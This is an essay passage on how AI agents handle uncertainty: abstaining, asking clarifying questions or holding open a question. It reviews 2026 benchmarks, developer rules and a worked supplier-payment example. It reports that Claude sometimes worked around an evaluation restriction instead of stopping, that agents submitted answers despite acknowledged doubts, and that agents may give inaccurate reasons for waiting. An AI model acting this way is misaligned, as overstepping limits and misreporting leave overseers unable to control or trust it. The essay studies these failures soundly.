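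*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the lost performance to a mismatch in intent rather than to unreliability. When a request is incomplete, a model tends to infer what a typical user would probably want and answer that provisionally, instead of repeatedly asking for more information. The paper's remedy, rewriting the input to express the particular user's intentions, recovers a substantial part of the lost performance.

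If a user can correct a bad draft in one short message, an early guess that is right half the time may help her more than a question. The cutoff view allows for this, since a small loss from errors lowers the threshold for answering. But this holds only if errors are easy to correct, and Laban and Hayashi's models kept using their early mistakes. A system that guesses should at least keep track of which details it guessed, so it can revise them when the user supplies the real ones.

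### Searching and changes of context

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports that models abstained less often on unanswerable questions when they had a search tool. Half of the 1,188 test questions were answerable. The other half were not, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. When the researchers let o4-mini search more times, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse.

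The search results partly explain this. Six models abstained about 89 to 99% of the time when every relevant document suggested that a question had no answer, but only 16 to 20% of the time when every one seemed to support an answer. Documents suggesting that there was no answer made up only 13 to 22% of what the models retrieved, because people write far more about what is known than about what isn't. So a model that keeps searching until something looks like an answer will usually find something. Prompts that encouraged abstention raised it by 10 to 13 percentage points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points.

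The study also tested GPT-4o-mini in conversations of up to nine turns, always ending with the same questions. The model abstained about as often as before, or slightly more, when the earlier questions were unanswerable, and less often when they were answerable. Earlier turns therefore affected later abstention, but the earlier questions were different, so the effect can't come from a question the model has kept open. It looks more like a habit picked up from the conversation.

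Context can also matter within a single message. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models on correlations that didn't establish a cause, such as a 40% fall in report-writing time at a firm that had adopted AI while also improving its workflow. One kind of prompt asked for an academic examination of the causal relationships, and the other asked for advice to present at a management meeting. Each model answered 60 of each kind. Depending on the model, 92 to 100% of the academic replies named a specific alternative explanation or a needed comparison, but only 7 to 18% of the business replies did.

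Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their business advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", which raised the share of cautious replies to between 73% and 100%. The models could evidently identify the problem, and a review helped them mention it. But the academic prompt and the request to reconsider both mentioned causation, and the business prompt did not, so that hint may explain part of the difference. The scoring also rewarded caveats, so a reply could recommend adopting AI and still count as cautious. And because the academic and business prompts ran in separate sessions, no model abandoned an abstention it had already made.

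Engineers can also build the review into the system. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors a model's written reasoning for 102 phrases that express doubt, such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens (words or parts of words), the program checks how often these phrases have appeared. If they are more frequent than is normal for questions that have answers, it halts the reasoning, and the system can then abstain or ask the user for clarification. Like Wald's test, this method applies a cutoff repeatedly, and it only has to store the number of phrases counted so far.

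### How often agents ask

Agents can stop and ask instead of guessing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they do this. The benchmark has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators created three to five gaps in each task by removing a detail, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. For example, a query might have to count "quick pit stops" without any definition of quick. The agent could ask a simulated human, which supplied the missing detail if the question was about one of these gaps and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

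The table gives the results for database queries. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
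| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The software tasks went worse. No model asked about more than 37% of the gaps, and none solved more than 10% of the tasks.

The fall in solved tasks makes the better agents seem to ask less often than they do, because an agent must resolve every gap in a task to pass it. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, independently of the others. It will ask about all four in only 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39%. The share of gaps an agent asks about is therefore the better measure of whether it knows when to ask. Even by that measure, the two GPT models scored below 25%.

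Exploring the task seems to trigger many of the questions. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps when it could look through the database, but only 11% when it had just the written instructions. An agent often can't tell that "quick" needs a definition until it has searched for one. So deciding once, at the start, whether the request is clear enough is a poor substitute for checking as the work goes on.

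Models often don't ask a question even when they have doubts. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models more often failed earlier, by acting on a wrong belief without noticing a gap. Raising the confidence threshold could help an agent that recognizes its doubt, but not one that is confident because it has overlooked the problem.

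Training can improve how models ask about gaps in a task. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. The model then asked about more gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. Leaving aside the final reward, asking a question raises the expected score whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The training therefore sets a cutoff on the probability that a question is useful, rather than on the probability that an answer is right.

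### Developers' rules on asking

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which accompanied the revision of 29 October 2026, OpenAI explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, under the new version the model should check with the user if it expects that she might not endorse her own request on reflection, or if a new opportunity comes up that she might want. It should also seek clarification as needed and not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

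Mowshowitz quotes a passage that bears directly on the independence claim. According to the passage, the model may help users think about what they would want on reflection, but it should not treat its prediction of a user's eventual decision as a decision she has already made. An agent could be 99.9% sure that a manager would approve a payment if asked, and still have no approval. High confidence doesn't seem to permit action in this case. A defender of the cutoff view can reply that the agent has estimated the wrong probability. If the question is whether the manager *has* approved the payment, the probability may be close to zero, and the agent should not pay. This reply works only if someone has already decided that a payment needs an actual approval.

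Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as placing more emphasis on character and virtue. A developer who relies on character has to trust the model to recognise when to pause, whereas a specific rule is easier to test.

Published rules also don't guarantee that models will follow them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In the same month, Anthropic reported that when Claude couldn't finish an evaluation task as given, it sometimes worked around the restriction instead of stopping (Neely, 2026, *Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task*).

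### What a held abstention would record

HiL-Bench lists every gap, with a description and the information that resolves it, but the agents never see this list. An agent that kept such a list itself would have much of what the held-judgment view requires.

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. On Monday, a regular supplier sends an invoice for £10,000 with new bank details. The finance manager has emailed to say the invoice is fine to pay, but she didn't mention the new account, and company rules require her to approve any new account. The agent could store the following record.

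| Field | Entry for this payment |
|---|---|
| Question | Has the finance manager approved paying this invoice into the new account? |
| Reason for not acting | Her email approves the invoice but doesn't mention the account |
| What would settle it | Her answer about the account, or an entry in the company's list of approved accounts |
| Owner | The finance manager, then her deputy from Wednesday |
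| Review condition | A reply, a change to the list, or 9 am on Wednesday |
| Exit condition | Pay if the account is approved, cancel if it is refused, or pass the question to the deputy if there is no reply by Wednesday |
| Default if nobody replies | On Friday, leave the invoice unpaid and tell the manager and the supplier |

The record has separate fields for the reason the agent is not acting now and for "what would settle it", meaning the evidence that would remove that reason. The two are easy to confuse, but an agent that wrote only "low confidence" as its reason would not know what evidence to look for. The owner matters because a question addressed to nobody in particular may go unanswered. The default matters because sometimes nobody will reply, and the agent shouldn't have to decide on Friday how to interpret the silence.

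Leaving the invoice unpaid is a sensible default here, since a late payment is easier to fix than a fraudulent one. Doing nothing would be a bad default for an agent that controls a hospital's oxygen supply. Neely accepts that stopping can destroy value and that a hard stop at the wrong moment is also a failure, and argues that someone should decide in advance when a pause is acceptable.

### The payment, step by step

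A second agent uses a bare cutoff. At each turn it estimates the probability that the manager has approved the account, compares that probability with a threshold, and stores nothing. If paying without approval loses the whole £10,000 and withholding payment costs £100 in staff time, paying is the better choice only when the chance of a mistake is below 1%, so the threshold is 0.99. On Monday, both agents put the probability of approval at 0.95. Paying would have an expected loss of £500, and neither agent pays.

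Each row below assumes that the payment has not yet gone out.

| Event | Bare cutoff | Stored record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning: the invoice arrives | Withholds payment | Withholds payment, stores the question and asks the manager |
| Monday afternoon: the supplier emails again to say that the manager has agreed | Raises its estimate to 0.991 and pays | Leaves the question open, because this isn't one of the listed kinds of evidence |
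| Tuesday: a colleague asks the agent to clear all overdue invoices, in a new session that doesn't mention the change of account | Estimates 0.995 and pays | Finds the open question and leaves this invoice out |
| Wednesday: the manager hasn't replied | Estimates 0.95 again and withholds payment | Sends the question to the deputy |
| Thursday: the deputy adds the account to the approved list | Estimates 0.999 and pays | Pays and closes the question |

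The bare cutoff fails on Monday afternoon because the agent's estimate is wrong, not because it uses a cutoff. The agent treats the second email as independent evidence, six times as likely if the manager has approved the account as if she hasn't, which moves the odds from 19 to 1 to 114 to 1. But whoever forged the first email could easily have sent the second. An accurate estimate would hardly change, and the agent would keep withholding payment. The record helps because the agent chose what would count as evidence before anyone put pressure on it.

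Tuesday's mistake comes from lost information, since 0.995 may be a reasonable estimate given only what is in the new session. Storing the full history would prevent this mistake too, provided that the agent found the relevant message and gave it enough weight. By Wednesday, the bare cutoff correctly withholds payment, but nobody is working on the question, and the cutoff would give the same output every day for a year.

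As in the earlier examples, a full probability-based policy could match the stored record at every step if its state included the pending question and its actions included reminders. The comparison therefore counts only against a cutoff that the system recomputes from its current input alone, which is roughly how a language model without memory works.

The record can also do worse than the bare cutoff. Suppose the record's author had listed only the manager's reply as evidence that would settle the question. When the account appeared on the approved list on Thursday, the agent with the bare cutoff would pay, while the agent with the record would keep waiting for an email from the manager, who is on holiday.

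### The costs of holding and asking

That last case is a *stale hold*, a question that stays open after something has settled it. How much harm it does depends on how long the agent takes to notice. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model a way to avoid it in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. In their model, an agent that lacks a piece of information can search the company's records, ask a human who is only sometimes available, or work on other parts of its task. After asking, it can keep searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer before the human replies.

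They compare this with a version in which the agent must stop searching once it has asked. In one worked example, the records have an even chance of containing the answer, and the human is available half the time. Letting the agent withdraw its question lowers the expected total loss from 3.60 to 3.55, where delaying the task by one period counts as a loss of 1. The reduction is small, but these values are assumed rather than measured, and a stale hold on an urgent payment could cause a much larger loss.

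With the same change, the probability that the human has to answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The agent asks immediately because it can take the question back, whereas an agent that couldn't would search first. Having other work to do while waiting for a reply can have a similar effect. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent asks, since fewer questions may mean better judgment or just more time wasted on searching.

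Too many requests are still a problem because several agents often share one person. Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents that stop at the same moment. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers can combine two discounts. The researchers prove that no method that scores each task separately can always pick the right question to answer first. In their example, an urgent question that its agent can probably answer from the records should go first when only one other question is waiting. If a third question arrives that only the human can answer, she should start with the other original question, because the agent with the urgent one will probably find its own answer in the meantime. In simulations of three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other had costs 18 to 31% lower on average than three common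 rules for when to ask.

In HiL-Bench, between 44% and 74% of the agents' questions were irrelevant, depending on the model and the kind of task. These figures may be too high, since sensible questions about things the annotators hadn't listed also counted as irrelevant. But a manager who finds half the questions useless has a good reason to stop reading them carefully.

Asking for approval could be worse than not acting if the manager approves requests without reading them. Suppose the account is fraudulent in all of the 5% of cases in which she hasn't approved it. If she reads every request, she stops every fraudulent payment. If she approves half of the requests unread, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × £10,000 = £250 per invoice, more than the £100 for withholding payment. There is plenty of evidence that people rely too much on machines. Okumura cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and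 Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and military systems, on people's tendency to adopt automated advice without checking it. An approval request isn't quite the same as advice, so how often people approve agents' requests unread needs to be measured separately. A designer can reduce the risk by making the exit condition a particular check, such as a phone call to the supplier on the old number, instead of a click on "approve".

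The stated reason may also be wrong. In Ling and colleagues' study, models cited the problem as their reason for abstentions that an extra option had prompted. Similarly, an agent might write that it is waiting because the bank details changed, when an unusual company name actually stopped it. The agent may then give another reason not to pay after the deputy confirms the details, and it may pay without asking if a familiar company sends new bank details. A false reason does more harm in a record than in a chat, because people will spend time supplying evidence to resolve it.

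### A test at equal confidence

Researchers could test whether an agent keeps a question open by applying the two-route test described earlier, using two histories that leave it equally confident. In one history, the agent sees the doubtful invoice on Monday, declines to pay and moves on to other work. In the other, it does the same work first and sees the invoice only on Thursday. By then, both versions have the same facts about the payment. A new message then arrives, and the researchers record whether the agent pays.

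If the agent recomputes a cutoff from the facts, it should pay at the same rate after both histories. If its abstention is a held judgment, having declined on Monday should make it less likely to pay after a message that doesn't settle its question, but should make little difference after one that does. If the true rates of payment were 50% and 70%, about 90 episodes with each history would usually be enough to detect the difference.

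Asking the agent to state its confidence as a probability could change what it does next, so the researchers should ask in a separate copy of each episode. They would then compare episodes in which the two figures are close, for example within two percentage points of each other. Where they can, they should use the model's answer probabilities instead of stated percentages.

The penalties the agent still faces must also be the same after both histories, as Wang and colleagues' model shows. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. After five failed searches, the next one has about a 2% chance of success. If the penalty for interrupting the human is 60 times the penalty for a period of delay, an agent that hasn't yet asked should search again, because success would avoid the larger penalty. An agent that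 has already asked should wait, because it has already incurred that penalty. The two agents have the same beliefs and should act differently only because they face different penalties. In the payment test, the researchers could remove this difference by telling the agent, after either history, that no reply can arrive before the deadline and that nobody is available to ask.

A language model might also decline to pay on Thursday only because it has already declined something in the same conversation. GPT-4o-mini behaved a little like this when Xie, Gopinath and colleagues put other unanswerable questions before the one they were testing. Adding a third history, in which the agent declines an unrelated request on Monday, would test for this. If that lowers the rate of payment just as much, the agent is declining out of habit rather than keeping this particular question open.

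If an agent writes down its open questions, the researchers can edit only that record and see whether its behavior changes. One version of the record might require the manager's reply before payment, while another might accept either the reply or an entry in the approved list. If the entry appears before the manager replies, an agent guided by its record should pay only under the second version. Ordinary software that blocks payments until a listed condition is met would also pass this test, because it is built to follow the record. The test is therefore mainly informative about agents that can read the record but are free to ignore it.

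Similar edits can test the agent's stated reason for waiting. If the reason is that the account is new, the researchers can restore the old account in one copy of the episode and replace the unusual company name in another. An agent with an accurate record should pay in the first copy and keep waiting in the second.
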